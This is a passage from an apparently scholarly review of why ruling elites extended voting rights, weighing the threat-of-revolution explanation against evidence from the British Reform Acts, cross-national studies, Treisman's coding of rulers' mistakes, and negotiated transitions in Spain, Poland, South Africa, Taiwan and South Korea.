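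The evidence on police budgets is weaker. After 1835, towns with a Swing offender arrested within 10 km spent about 8 pence per head on police, against about 6 pence elsewhere. The difference is only marginally statistically significant, and it dates from about six years after the riots.

Cox and colleagues also looked for signs of fear and found few. MPs from riot-hit counties did not talk more about disorder than other county MPs, and riot-hit places did not send more petitions for reform. Of the 86 county MPs, biographers describe only five as both fearing revolution and supporting reform. But the test of speeches leaves out the word "revolution", on the grounds that MPs used it only to describe the bill. This is a serious gap, because Macaulay had told the Commons that the bill was the best security against a revolution.

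Aidt and Franck's study of the election tested whether voters were simply rewarding the Whigs for crushing the riots. The Whigs did better in counties where courts handed down harsher sentences and worse in those where the government sent special judges to try rioters, but allowing for both hardly changed the effect of the riots. Cox and colleagues admit that police reform was not under active discussion in 1831, so voters are unlikely to have been rewarding the Whigs for a future police force.

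It is hard to tell from an election result whether voters feared revolution or were angry about burnt hayricks, and many probably felt both. Either way, disorder among the poor led the elite to share power with a different group. If Cox and colleagues are right, the elite did this partly to control the poor better.

### Was the threat a bluff?

None of these studies covers the most dramatic moment, May 1832. The political historian Joseph Hamburger argued in *James Mill and the Art of Revolution* (1963) that reformers largely staged the threat of revolution that month. James Mill, the philosopher and father of John Stuart Mill, believed a ruling class would never give up power unless it was afraid. He did not want violence, so he sought to make the rulers believe that violence was coming. Hamburger traced how reformers in Mill's circle, and allies such as the organiser Francis Place, used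 newspapers and private warnings to ministers to present an angry but mostly orderly public as a nation about to rise. He also argued that later historians had relied too much on Place's own papers, which naturally made the danger, and Place's part in managing it, look large.

E. P. Thompson took the opposite view in *The Making of the English Working Class*, published in the same year. He thought Britain had come very close to revolution in the autumn of 1831 and again in May 1832, and had avoided it because middle-class radicals were willing to settle.

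The violence of 1831 was real, including the riots in Bristol. But Hamburger's case that reformers exaggerated the threat of revolution is strongest for the days of May 1832, because most of the people making the threats would have had to lead a rising themselves, and they had a great deal to lose. Aidt and Franck note some evidence that middle-class reform groups supported that month's protests, even if they didn't wholly organise them. This evidence could support either view, since organisation would have made the opposition better at both bluffing and fighting.

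The price of government debt gives one clue to what the elite believed, as distinct from what the reformers intended. Aidt and Franck report that the political scientists Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that yields on British bonds rose before the Act and fell back as soon as it passed. Investors evidently saw a risk, though they may have feared a long political deadlock as much as a revolution.

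### Hyde Park and Disraeli, 1867

The Conservatives passed the second Reform Act soon after helping to defeat a less extensive bill. Russell's Liberal government had proposed that bill in 1866, and Conservatives and rebel Liberals defeated it, causing the government to fall. Lord Derby then formed a Conservative minority government, with Benjamin Disraeli leading in the Commons.

In July 1866 the Reform League, which campaigned for working men's votes, tried to hold a meeting in Hyde Park in London. The government locked the gates, the crowd pushed over the railings, and fights with the police went on for days. Disraeli introduced his own bill in March 1867, with many safeguards to limit the number of poor voters. On 6 May the League met in Hyde Park again, despite a government ban. Ministers had troops and police ready but did not use them, and the home secretary, Spencer Walpole, resigned.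 On 17 May Disraeli accepted a Liberal backbencher's amendment that removed one of the main safeguards and gave the vote to several hundred thousand more men.

The labour historian Royden Harrison linked the unrest to reform, though he did not claim that Britain was on the brink of revolution. He argued that by the 1860s skilled workers had become respectable enough for the elite to trust them with the vote, and organised enough to be dangerous without it. The government had just lost a confrontation in a London park, which gave it good reason to settle quickly.

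Maurice Cowling, in *1867: Disraeli, Gladstone and Revolution* (1967), explained the same events from inside Parliament. Disraeli's party had been in opposition for most of the previous twenty years, and he wanted to stay in office and keep the Liberals divided. He could therefore accept almost any amendment from a radical, provided it did not come from William Gladstone, the Liberal leader in the Commons. Gertrude Himmelfarb, writing in 1966, gave more weight to Conservatives' beliefs. She argued that they could risk extending the vote because they did not think a poor man would necessarily use it against his betters.

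Disraeli gave both kinds of reason. The day after he accepted the amendment, he wrote to a colleague that it would end the agitation and finish off Gladstone. The agitation is the weaker explanation for how far he went, since the smaller Liberal bill might have quieted it a year earlier. But it helps explain why a government that disliked reform took up the question at all. Gladstone still won the next election, in 1868, the first in which the new voters took part.

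The Act seems to have calmed the towns. *Ballot or Bullet* (Marcucci, Rohner and Saia, 2023) compared 184 boroughs in England and Wales over 1868 and 1869, using newspaper reports of riots and disturbances. The Act roughly doubled the number of voters, and an increase of that size cut the chance of unrest in a given month by more than 12 percentage points, about half the usual level. Unrest fell only once people had voted, more than a year after the Act became law, as one would expect if they put little trust in promises, which the commitment problem implies. But the fall in unrest doesn't prove that the elite widened the vote to achieve it.

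### 1884

The third Act gave householders in the countryside the vote on the same terms as those in the towns. Gladstone's Liberals had a majority in the Commons and wanted the change. The Lords held it up in the summer of 1884 because they first wanted to see how the government would redraw the constituencies. The party leaders settled the matter between themselves in the autumn.

There were big demonstrations, but Aidt and Franck describe them as the work of Radical and Liberal leaders trying to put pressure on their own Whig allies. The protests of 1867 were organised too. Unlike the labourers of 1830, these crowds had leaders with a definite political aim, and by 1884 some of those leaders were in the governing party, so it would be odd to count the protests as the poor frightening the elite.

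### What MPs wanted over ninety years

Basu and colleagues criticize work that stresses riots, because studies of a single Act can make too much of whatever happened just before it. They set out to measure what MPs wanted between 1830 and 1918, including the years when reform failed. They collected 300 Commons votes on the franchise and used 34 of the clearest to place MPs on a scale by the share of men they would give the vote, from 0 to 100%.

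For example, in July 1839 the Commons rejected a petition for universal male suffrage from the Chartists, a mass movement of mainly working people, by 235 votes to 46. About 19% of men had the vote, and the petition would have given it to nearly all of them. The method assumes that an MP votes for whichever option is nearer to what he wants, so those who supported the petition must have wanted more than 59% of men to vote, the halfway point between the two options, and those who opposed it less. Looking at how an MP voted on several such proposals narrows the range of what he could have wanted.

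From the 1840s to the 1910s, Liberals wanted a franchise more than 50 percentage points wider than Conservatives did, other things equal. In the two decades after 1832, the median Liberal MP already wanted at least twice as many voters as that year's Act had created. By 1884 he wanted about 80% of men to have the vote, far more than that year's Act enfranchised. Liberal leaders wanted a narrower franchise than their party did, and they delayed reform by controlling what came up for debate. The party therefore did not need the threat of unrest to make it extend the vote in 1884.

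Conservative views on the franchise hardly changed during the nineteenth century. Until after 1906, the records of about three-quarters of Conservatives suggested that they favoured a narrower franchise than their own party had passed in 1867. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Conservatives had come to trust the working man by 1867, and fits Cowling's or Harrison's account better.

MPs in both parties were also more cautious about extending the vote where earnings in their constituency were more unequal. Liberals from very unequal constituencies would enfranchise a share of men about 9 points smaller than Liberals from fairly equal ones would. For Conservatives, the gap was 13 points. This supports Boix, who co-wrote the study, but does not directly contradict Acemoglu and Robinson, because a constituency average is weak evidence of how dangerous the poor were.

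The method gives each MP one fixed preference for his whole career, so its estimate of opinion in the Commons can change only as members come and go. The threat theory predicts that fear would change some MPs' minds temporarily, and the method would mostly miss this. Basu and colleagues did find that only 217 of 4,077 MPs voted inconsistently on the key divisions, so lasting conversions were probably rare.

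The First World War is the exception. In June 1914 an MP's position on the scale accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in votes on the franchise. By June 1917 it accounted for about half, because many Conservatives who had always opposed universal male suffrage were voting for it. Britain had begun conscription in January 1916, strikes broke out in the spring of 1917, and the tsar had just fallen in Russia. Basu and colleagues conclude that the war had made it too damaging to keep excluding poorer men. The elite had reason to fear unrest at home, but it also needed these men to fight and work, and the voting records do not distinguish between these motives.

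### How secure was the elite?

The elite was less secure in 1831 and 1832 than in 1867 or 1884, although much of the danger did not come from the people who had burned the barns. The army and the courts had dealt with them by the time the bill appeared. The remaining danger was that middle-class reformers might stop paying taxes and lose control of the urban crowds, or stop trying to control them. In 1867 the landed classes were in little danger of losing their property or their lives, but the government risked looking helpless in Hyde Park and Disraeli risked losing office. By 1884 the elite was as secure as it had been all century, and a governing party widened the vote because its members wanted to and expected to gain from it.

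The 1884 Act is weak evidence against the claim that rulers give way only to threats. The Liberals who passed it were competing for votes under rules that earlier, more frightened Parliaments had made, and the Act mainly weakened their opponents' advantage in the countryside.

Fear by itself did not produce reform either. Cox and colleagues counted mentions of riots and of parliamentary reform in newspapers from 1750 to 1850, and found that the two did not rise and fall together in the eighty years before 1830. In the Peterloo massacre of 1819, cavalry charged a peaceful reform meeting at St Peter's Field in Manchester and killed more than a dozen people. The government answered the outcry with new laws against meetings and the radical press. In 1830, by contrast, the government already wanted reform, and fear helped it get past its opponents.

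The elite's belief in a threat of revolt could bring about reform nearly as well as a real threat could. Fear of revolution could move a voter near the fires in Kent, or a Tory peer in May 1832, even if he misjudged the chances of one. The threat was easier to believe in because informed people in England knew that the French had overthrown their king in three days in July 1830. The belief also lasted because nobody tested it. Wellington could not form a government, so he never found out whether the reformers would have fought.

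The Chartists called a mass meeting in London for 10 April 1848, and many people expected an insurrection. Ministers brought in troops and enrolled tens of thousands of special constables. The meeting was smaller than the organisers had promised, the crowd went home, and Parliament did not widen the vote for another nineteen years.

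## Does the threat explanation hold in other countries?

British politicians left an unusually full record of their reasons, but Britain is only one country. Other researchers have tested the threat explanation on dozens of countries. Their method reveals less about individual motives, but it can show whether Britain was typical.

The studies' results seem to contradict one another, largely because they test different claims. The easiest claim to show is that unrest came before reform, and it is harder to show that fear of the unrest caused the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson make a stronger claim, that rulers extended the vote because it would still bind them after the danger had passed, while a promise of money would not. In the threat theory as Aidt and Franck describe it, riots make the elite perceive danger, and that perception leads to reform. Statistical studies usually have data on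 the riots and the reform, but researchers have to infer the fear.

### Unrest usually came first

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) reviewed the history of 270 moves towards democracy between 1800 and 2015. Historians mention protests, strikes or other mass action before 75% to 84% of them, depending on the definition of democracy.

*Conquered or Granted?* (2009), by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, covers the whole world from the first representative institutions onwards and, by Treisman's count, 348 extensions of the franchise. Przeworski measured the threat by demonstrations, riots and strikes, and found that extensions were more frequent after unrest. He concluded that the poorer classes had won the vote by fighting for it. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, point out that his test of the threat covers the period after the First World War, when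 many European men already had the vote. They add that, to keep as many cases as possible, he mostly compares unrest with reform without allowing for other influences. A slump or a weak government could produce both strikes and reform.

Przeworski explains women's suffrage differently, arguing that parties treated it as a way to win elections. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds the same logic in the largest group of countries, the 44% where women gained the vote gradually after some men already had it. In another 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage. The threat theory is about class, so even if it is right, it doesn't explain how women, half the adult population, got the vote.

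For more recent cases, Treisman cites the political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, who studied 78 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008. About half took place amid conflict over who should get what. The other half count against the view that democracy always comes from a struggle between rich and poor. Haggard and Kaufman examined whether such conflict was present, but not whether the new democracies committed anyone to redistribution.

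The economist Roger Congleton objects that no country had a large revolt before every liberal reform, and that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues quote him in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* before setting out their own evidence. His point rules out the theory that unrest is always necessary or always enough for reform. Unrest could still have made reform more likely, and the statistical studies try to measure by how much.

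### Revolutions next door

The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen used revolutions abroad to measure how threatened an elite was likely to feel at home. This avoids part of the difficulty with domestic riots, because a revolution in a neighbouring country is less closely tied to a government's own problems. Both rulers and people who want change still learn from it that change is possible.

They counted an event as revolutionary if, for a month or more, at least two armed blocs with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state. They found 42 such events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main results on the 16 major ones. Two of their three measures gave more weight to events that were nearby or in a country with a related language. They left out each country's own revolutions. They then looked at the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European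 countries, and at the dates of reforms in a wider group of up to 21 countries.

One extra revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote elsewhere. It also raised the odds of a reform by 75%. If the chance of reform in an ordinary year were 5%, that would take it to a little over 8%. Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of about 30 points, but this assumes an extra revolution every year indefinitely. The effect of a single revolution starts at two points and then fades.

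Denmark in 1848 is a good example of the mechanism. The political scientist Kurt Weyland, quoted by Aidt and colleagues, describes a king who had time to watch the fighting in Vienna and Berlin. The king promised the crowds outside his palace a liberal constitution before fighting could break out in Copenhagen.

The main weakness is that European revolutions came in waves, in 1820, 1830, 1848 and at the end of the First World War. The effects of anything else that swept the continent in those years, such as a new political idea or a bad harvest, could be mistaken for the effect of revolution. Researchers normally deal with this by controlling for whatever was particular to each year. But country and year together account for 98% of the variation in the simple count of revolutions, which leaves almost nothing to study. They account for 87% when nearby revolutions are given more weight. With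 the weighted count, Aidt and Jensen still find an effect, but it is slightly smaller and only marginally statistically significant. The result is somewhat firmer when they use the previous year's revolutions instead.

Aidt and Jensen also asked whether countries were simply copying one another's reforms. Reforms abroad made no difference to the size of the electorate, but they helped predict when a country would reform, and allowing for them made the estimated effect of revolutions smaller. In Aidt and Jensen's model, copying can be a response to danger, since a ruler who sees a neighbour make concessions may conclude that the neighbour knows of a danger. They can't distinguish this from ordinary imitation with their data.

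Aidt and Leon used drought in a similar way for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. Droughts can lead to riots because they cut incomes and push people into overcrowded cities. They estimated that drought, by causing riots, made democratic change 16.7 percentage points more likely. The estimate assumes that drought affects politics only by causing riots, which is doubtful because drought can also empty the treasury or make a government more dependent on foreign donors.

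Case-by-case reading of the history has produced less support for the threat explanation. In an unpublished 2012 paper, the political scientist David Art looked for evidence that fear of revolution had prompted 16 Western democratizations in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. According to Treisman, Art found significant evidence in two cases and ambiguous support in three. The sample is small, and rulers do not always record their fears. But Art studied much the same region and period as Aidt and Jensen. Both may be right, because an average effect of two points per revolution could come from a strong effect in a few countries and none in the rest.

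### Did the vote serve as a promise?

Aidt and Jensen set aside the question of commitment. Rulers in their model can reform or repress but cannot offer money, so the model cannot explain why they would prefer to give votes rather than money.

Treisman looked for the commitment directly, by asking four questions about each case:

1. Did ordinary people mobilise against the elite?
2. Were their demands at least partly economic?
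3. Did the rulers respond by widening the political rights of those protesting?
4. Did the reform commit the elite to redistribution, and did the protests then die down?

By Treisman's count, only 4% to 6% of cases probably or very probably fit the threat explanation. South Africa in 1994 is the clearest, because the white elite may well have feared revolution and the settlement included redistribution. Treisman also includes Belgium in 1848, Sweden in 1917–19 and Britain's Third Reform Act, the last because rural demonstrations had alarmed some nervous members of Parliament. Including Britain seems generous, since the governing party wanted the reform anyway.

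The threat explanation does not fit Greece's move to democracy in 1974, although mass protest preceded it. According to Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020), students protested against the military government throughout 1973, mainly about politics and the running of the universities. The colonels conceded nothing to the protesters and sent in tanks, and at least 34 people died. Democracy came the following year, after the regime's leader, Dimitrios Ioannidis, backed a coup in Cyprus that provoked a Turkish invasion. His fellow officers refused to fight Turkey and handed power to a civilian.

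Other cases don't fit the threat explanation for different reasons. Some rulers fell before they could concede anything, and their successors introduced democracy. Some crowds had no interest in redistribution, like those in Armenia in 1997–98, who were protesting over the disputed territory of Nagorno-Karabakh. Poland's Communists hoped that sharing power with the opposition would win support for painful price reforms, which is nearly the reverse of buying off the poor.

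But the 4% to 6% figure probably understates the share of reforms that fear caused. If a terrified king widened the vote to satisfy a crowd demanding a constitution, his case would fail the second of Treisman's questions because the demand was political. It would also fail the fourth if the crowd kept protesting. The true share probably lies between that figure and the 75% to 84% with unrest, but we can't tell where from these figures.

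The Russian local assemblies of 1864 allow a closer test, because one government set them all up under one law, three years after the tsar freed the serfs. The district assemblies, which looked after services such as schools and roads, had seats for landowners, townspeople and peasants in proportions that varied from place to place. Dower and colleagues compared the peasants' share of seats with how often peasants had rebelled in the decade before. Because the records of unrest are patchy, they also used two older conditions that made unrest more likely, which were how common serfdom had been and how divided the district was by religion.

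In tsarist Russia, peasants got fewer seats where there had been more unrest, which contradicts the simple idea that more unrest wins more rights. But this reform was quite different from extending a national franchise, because the tsar kept all national power.

In England in 1831, nearby riots had the opposite effect and helped reformers win seats. This may be because the Swing riots were one startling outbreak, while the Russian study measured ten years of trouble. Aidt and Jensen's results can't settle the matter, because their method compares each country with itself at other times and so removes any lasting difference between quiet and unruly countries.

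Przeworski raises a related doubt about Germany, the standard example of rulers who faced a constant threat of unrest and granted welfare instead of votes. He cites the economic historian Peter Lindert's finding that Bismarck's insurance schemes redistributed very little. If so, German workers had votes that counted for little and received little money, which is hard to explain with a model in which the rich can't use force.

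### Democratization by mistake

Treisman's larger claim is that most rulers who lost power had not meant to give any of it up. To avoid relying on one definition of democratization, he used eight. Some require a sharp rise on a scale of how democratic a country is, some require a country to cross a threshold, such as competitive elections in which at least half of men can vote, and the rest require both. Together they produced 316 episodes. He dropped 46 in which he could find no real reform, including Chile in 1909, which had crossed a threshold only because more men had learned to read.

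For each of the remaining 270, he summarized the events and historians' interpretations of them, using more than 2,000 sources in all. He then rated how well each of five theories fitted, from "very probably no" to "very probably yes". All five theories assume that rulers shared power on purpose. The figures below count only ratings of "probably yes" or "very probably yes", averaged over the eight definitions.

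| Why rulers chose to share power | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| To commit themselves to redistribution and so prevent revolution | 5% |
| To win new voters for the ruling party | 5% |
| To persuade people to fight in a war, or to disarm afterwards | 5% |
| To reduce patronage and corruption | 2% |
| To end a long deadlock with a compromise | 16% |
| At least one of these | 29% |

At least one of the five theories fits 22% to 39% of cases, depending on the definition. Mistakes by the rulers probably or very probably contributed in 67% to 85%. Some cases count towards both figures, because a ruler could make a mistake and then bargain. In Chile, General Pinochet called a referendum, lost it, and then negotiated protection for the armed forces. If such cases are excluded, the five theories explain only 6% to 15%.

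Treisman counts a ruler's choice as a mistake if another feasible choice would have served the ruler better, usually by giving the regime a better chance of survival. A ruler who reasoned well from wrong information can still have made a mistake. A gamble worth taking is not a mistake even if it fails, and neither is deliberately giving up power to avoid bloodshed. Treisman groups the mistakes into ten kinds, and half of all cases involved at least two.

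| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Paraguay's General Stroessner groomed a son whom the officers distrusted |
| Violence that turned more people against the regime | 22% | In Bangladesh in 1990, the shooting of students set off nationwide protests |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Pinochet was sure he would win |
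| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% | Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| A major failure of foreign policy | 17% | Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falklands, expecting Britain not to fight |
| Dividing the regime's civilian supporters | 15% | Argentina's Juan Perón picked a fight with the Catholic bishops |
| Refusing a concession that might have calmed things | 13% | Louis-Philippe of France would not add even 50,000 voters in 1848 |
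| Too little repression or surveillance | 12% | Some leaders went on holiday while unrest spread |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% | Mikhail Gorbachev meant his reforms to revive the Communist Party |
| Choosing a leader who wanted reform or could not resist it | 8% | Spain's General Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor |

Mistakes became more common over time, contributing to 59% of cases in the first wave of democratization, from 1828 to 1926, and to 79% of those since 1963. The theories of deliberate choice do better in the first wave, when at least one of them fits about 46% of cases. Most of the examples behind those theories come from that period, and some of the theories hardly work outside it.

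### How far to trust the coding

Treisman published the summaries, which run to more than 2,300 pages, so anyone can check his judgements. He also asked a research assistant to classify 14 random cases from the same sources, without seeing his results. Both attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes. This is weak evidence that his judgements are reliable, because someone who answered "mistake" every time would also have matched him on 12. They agreed less about which mistakes had occurred. The assistant found a major failure of domestic policy in half the cases, while Treisman found one in only two. Treisman takes this as a sign that his judgements were cautious. It also suggests that a reader looking for a policy failure in the history of a fallen regime will usually find one.

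The categories make it easier to find mistakes in hindsight, because a ruler can err by conceding too much or too little, or by using too much force or too little. Once a regime has fallen, some other course nearly always looks better. Treisman did try to guard against this by excluding about 7% of the possible mistakes, because avoiding them would have required a different earlier history. The result also survives a fairly harsh test. If we removed one mistake from every case, about half the cases would still contain another.

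A bigger limitation is that Treisman studied only countries that democratized. Rulers who stay in power also lose wars, quarrel with bishops and shoot protesters, and unless we know how often, we can't tell how much these mistakes raise the chance of democracy. He acknowledges this and makes no general causal claim, and his percentages describe only how democracy came about in the countries where it did.

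The list of cases also covers more than extensions of the vote. It includes Britain in 1832, 1885 and 1918 but omits the Act of 1867, which doubled the electorate. Many of the other cases are countries where a military government fell and elections returned, as in Argentina in 1983. Acemoglu and Robinson applied their later work to such cases too, so it's fair to test their explanation there. But a poor fit with modern military regimes is weak evidence about why nineteenth-century parliaments gave poorer people the vote.

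Mistakes by rulers can also fit the threat explanation. In Aidt and Jensen's model, nobody can see how strong the opposition is, so a sensible ruler may concede nothing and be overthrown. Treisman would often count that as a mistake of information, but the threat theory explains it just as well, since the danger was real and the ruler underrated it. Louis-Philippe, for example, refused a modest reform and lost his throne in February 1848. Within weeks, the king of Denmark had conceded reform. Treisman counts the French case as a mistake and the Danish one as a deliberate choice, yet the Danish king was acting partly on what had just happened in France.

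Most of the mistakes in the table could remove a ruler from power only because other people were able to exploit them. Shooting students is dangerous if thousands of others will come out into the streets, offending officers is dangerous if they command the troops, and losing a referendum matters if the rest of the junta won't help annul it. So even if Treisman is right that few rulers conceded out of fear, the consequences of their mistakes still depended on the power of other people. The clearest exception is choosing a leader who turns out to want reform. Juan Carlos and his prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, dismantled Franco's system from the positions it had given them.

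## What did rulers gain by negotiating their way out of power?

Suárez abolished Franco's system with the votes of Franco's own parliament. In November 1976 its members, who had never faced a free election, voted 425 to 59 for a law that would replace them with an elected chamber. They gave up power, but most could expect to keep their property, pensions and freedom, and some hoped to win seats under the new rules.

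A *negotiated transition* is a change of regime in which rulers accept free elections and their opponents accept limits on what the winners can do to the old rulers. These guarantees can include an amnesty, reserved seats in parliament, an army that keeps its officers, or a constitution that is hard to amend. The classic account is *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), by the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who compared countries in southern Europe and Latin America. They argued that a transition starts with a split inside the regime between hardliners, who want to go on ruling as before, and softliners, who think the regime will eventually need voters' approval and look for people in the opposition they can negotiate with.

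### Why the two sides find it hard to agree

Przeworski modeled this as a simple game in *Democracy and the Market* (1991). He calls the softliners reformers and divides the opposition into moderates, who would accept guarantees for the old rulers, and radicals, who would not. The reformers can side with the hardliners or the moderates, and the moderates can side with the radicals or the reformers. Both rank the four possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

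| Reformers side with | Moderates side with | Result | Rank for reformers | Rank for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliners | Radicals | The regime survives unchanged | 2 | 1 |
| Hardliners | Reformers | The regime survives and makes some concessions | 4 | 2 |
| Moderates | Radicals | Democracy without guarantees | 1 | 4 |
| Moderates | Reformers | Democracy with guarantees | 3 | 3 |

The reformers get a higher payoff by staying with the hardliners whatever the moderates do (2 rather than 1, or 4 rather than 3). The moderates can see this, so they settle for concessions, and the regime relaxes a little and survives.

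Przeworski thought this described Poland in 1980 and 1981. The opposition would have let the Communists win an election as long as it could compete. But secret polls put the party's support at about 3%, and no believable voting system could have turned that into a victory.

Reformers with supporters of their own may like democracy with guarantees best, which swaps the 3 and the 4 in their column. But the deal can still fail, because once the reformers have broken with the hardliners, the moderates can get their own favourite result by joining the radicals and dropping the guarantees. That leaves the reformers with their worst result. This is the commitment problem in reverse, because the people leaving power must trust a promise that the people taking power could break. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, use this problem to explain why Muammar Gaddafi turned down offers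 of exile in 2011 and held on until Libyan rebels killed him.

The guarantees therefore need backing, often from the army, because the moderates will keep their word if they fear a coup. Przeworski adds that the reformers must be able to win the hardliners' consent or sideline them, and the moderates must be able to restrain the radicals.

### Spain, 1976–78

The Spanish opposition organised huge strikes in early 1976 but couldn't bring the government down. It wanted a clean break, with a provisional government running the first elections. When Suárez put his law to a referendum in December 1976, the opposition asked people to stay at home. More than three-quarters of the electorate voted, and 94% of them approved it.

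The regime still had the army, the police and a working civil service, and the officers were loyal to Juan Carlos because Franco had chosen him. It could probably have carried on for some years. But it would have had to govern a much richer and better educated country than the one Franco had conquered, where employers were already bargaining with illegal unions.

Franco's people kept the monarchy, and nobody purged the army, the courts or the civil service. An amnesty law of October 1977 freed political prisoners and also protected officials who had committed crimes under the dictatorship. The voting system gave extra seats to thinly populated provinces, which tended to be conservative. In exchange, Suárez legalised the Communist Party, against the wishes of many generals, and the Communists accepted the king. Fear of a military coup held the bargain together, and officers attempted one in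 February 1981, when they stormed parliament and took its members hostage. The king ordered the army to stay loyal to the constitution, and the coup collapsed.

### Poland, 1989

Solidarity, Poland's independent trade union, had nearly ten million members before General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981 and banned it. By 1988 it was much weaker, and the strikes that year were far smaller than those of 1980. But Solidarity could still block economic reform, because the government needed to raise prices and workers would not accept this from the Communists.

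Jaruzelski still had the army and the police that had already crushed Solidarity once. But he could no longer count on Soviet help, and force would not repair the economy. Many in his party still opposed a deal. In January 1989 he and several colleagues had to threaten to resign before the party's central committee agreed to talks.

The Communists and their small allied parties were guaranteed 65% of the seats in the lower house, and the opposition could compete for the other 35% and for a new Senate. Parliament would also choose a powerful president, whom everyone expected to be Jaruzelski. The next elections, four years later, would be completely free.

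The plan fell apart within three months. Solidarity won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Jaruzelski became president by the narrowest possible margin. Then the allied parties, which had followed the Communists for forty years, changed sides, so the guaranteed 65% of seats no longer gave the Communists a majority. By September Poland had a government led by a Solidarity adviser. Treisman cites Poland as a case where the rulers misread public opinion. Had they read it accurately, they would have known that their majority depended on allies with no reason to stay loyal.

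Even so, the people who made the deal did quite well afterward. Jaruzelski served until 1990 and left office a free man, and the Communists' successor party won the parliamentary election of 1993.

### South Africa, 1990–94

The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, could paralyse the Black townships and, with its trade union allies, much of industry, but it could not defeat the army. The government had put down the township revolt of the mid-1980s under a state of emergency and might have done so again. But foreign banks had stopped lending in 1985, sanctions were hurting trade, and white people were a shrinking share of the population. President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, just as the collapse of communism in eastern Europe was depriving the movement of foreign support.

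The ruling National Party secured an unusually long list of guarantees. Albertus and Menaldo describe the main ones in the constitution of 1993:

- The National Party would sit in a Government of National Unity for five years.
- Cabinets were to decide by consensus.
- Provinces could adopt their own constitutions.
- Minorities could veto some decisions of local governments.
- A "sunset clause" protected soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white, from dismissal.

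By one account, the party preferred talks to a revolution because in talks "you retain a veto over the form of the new society". While campaigning for the presidency, Nelson Mandela warned crowds that "life will not change dramatically" after the election.

The National Party got little lasting power from these terms. It left the unity government in 1996, three years early, and voted to dissolve itself in 2005. White South Africans as a group did much better. Albertus and Menaldo report in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) that Black citizens still earned on average a sixth of what white citizens did, and that inequality was higher than at the end of apartheid.

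The constitution can't be the whole reason, because the ANC had large majorities and chose much of its economic policy itself. Some of its leaders also became rich. In an article on the book, the South African news outlet Daily Maverick notes that Cyril Ramaphosa, one of the constitution's main architects, had become one of the country's wealthier men as well as its president. The outlet doubts that the book's idea of a democracy designed for the old economic elite fits South Africa exactly.

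### Reforming in order to win

In Spain, Poland and South Africa, incumbents made deals with an opposition that could hurt them. In *Conceding and Thriving*, the political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong (2012) argue that some ruling parties reform without needing such a deal, because they expect to win free elections. A party can hold a free election and stay in government, they note, whereas a general who returns a country to civilian rule gives up office.

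A ruling party can be expected to concede reform when it has the resources to beat its rivals, sees a clear sign that its power is past its peak, and has leaders who decide that reform will keep it in power for longer. Those resources include an effective state, a nationwide organisation and a record of economic growth. The sign can be a bad election result, mass protests, an economic crisis or a foreign ally losing patience.

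*Democracy through Strength*, the opening chapter of Slater and Wong's 2022 book, adds the idea of a "bittersweet spot", where a regime no longer believes repression will restore stability but doesn't expect a fair election to ruin it. A party that waits too long can pass through this spot, and Slater and Wong's 2012 article says South Africa's National Party did. The political scientist Michael Miller, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), similarly argues that reform is most likely when it moves as little power as possible, either because the rulers are already weak or because they expect to be strong afterwards.

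Slater and Wong present reform from strength as an alternative to Acemoglu and Robinson's view that rulers concede to prevent an imminent revolt. They say any regime strong enough to do well in a democracy could also keep its old powers in the near term. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument requires the vote to be hard to withdraw, but Slater and Wong call reform from strength a "reversible experiment", which rulers will risk partly because they could try to undo it, as generals in Thailand and Myanmar succeeded in doing.

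### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan is their best case. The Kuomintang, which had ruled the island since losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, faced some pressure from below. Its vote share began to slip in the early 1980s, even though it controlled the elections. Inside Story's review of the book also mentions demands from civil society and a growing Taiwanese nationalist movement. But crowds never came close to overthrowing the party. When opponents illegally founded the Democratic Progressive Party in September 1986, President Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to arrest them, and he lifted martial law the following year.

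Foreign pressure mattered more, though it worked slowly. At the start of 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to the People's Republic of China. Slater and Wong say this pushed the party towards new thinking. At first it had the opposite effect. Chiang called off an election that was a week away, and a year later his government jailed the leaders of a protest in Kaohsiung. Then in 1984 gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence murdered Henry Liu, a journalist and critic of Chiang, at his home in California. Soong (2022), one of Chiang's closest aides, recalls in his memoir *The Inside Story of Taiwan's Quiet Revolution* that Chiang then sent him to sit in on intelligence briefings to find out what the agencies were doing.

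Historians still disagree about whether Chiang wanted democracy. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chiang Ching-kuo* describes him as either a well-meaning autocrat who laid the foundations for it or a sometimes brutal dictator who did what he had to do to save his party. In 1986 he told party leaders that the times had changed and the party must change with them, which fits either reading.

South Korea is a harder case for Slater and Wong's argument. In June 1987 huge crowds, including students and many office workers, filled the streets of Seoul and other cities for nearly three weeks. They wanted a direct presidential election, which President Chun Doo-hwan, a former general, had refused. Chun prepared to send in the army but held back. The United States had warned him against it, and Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games the next year. On 29 June Roh Tae-woo, Chun's chosen successor, accepted direct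 elections and most of the protesters' other demands.

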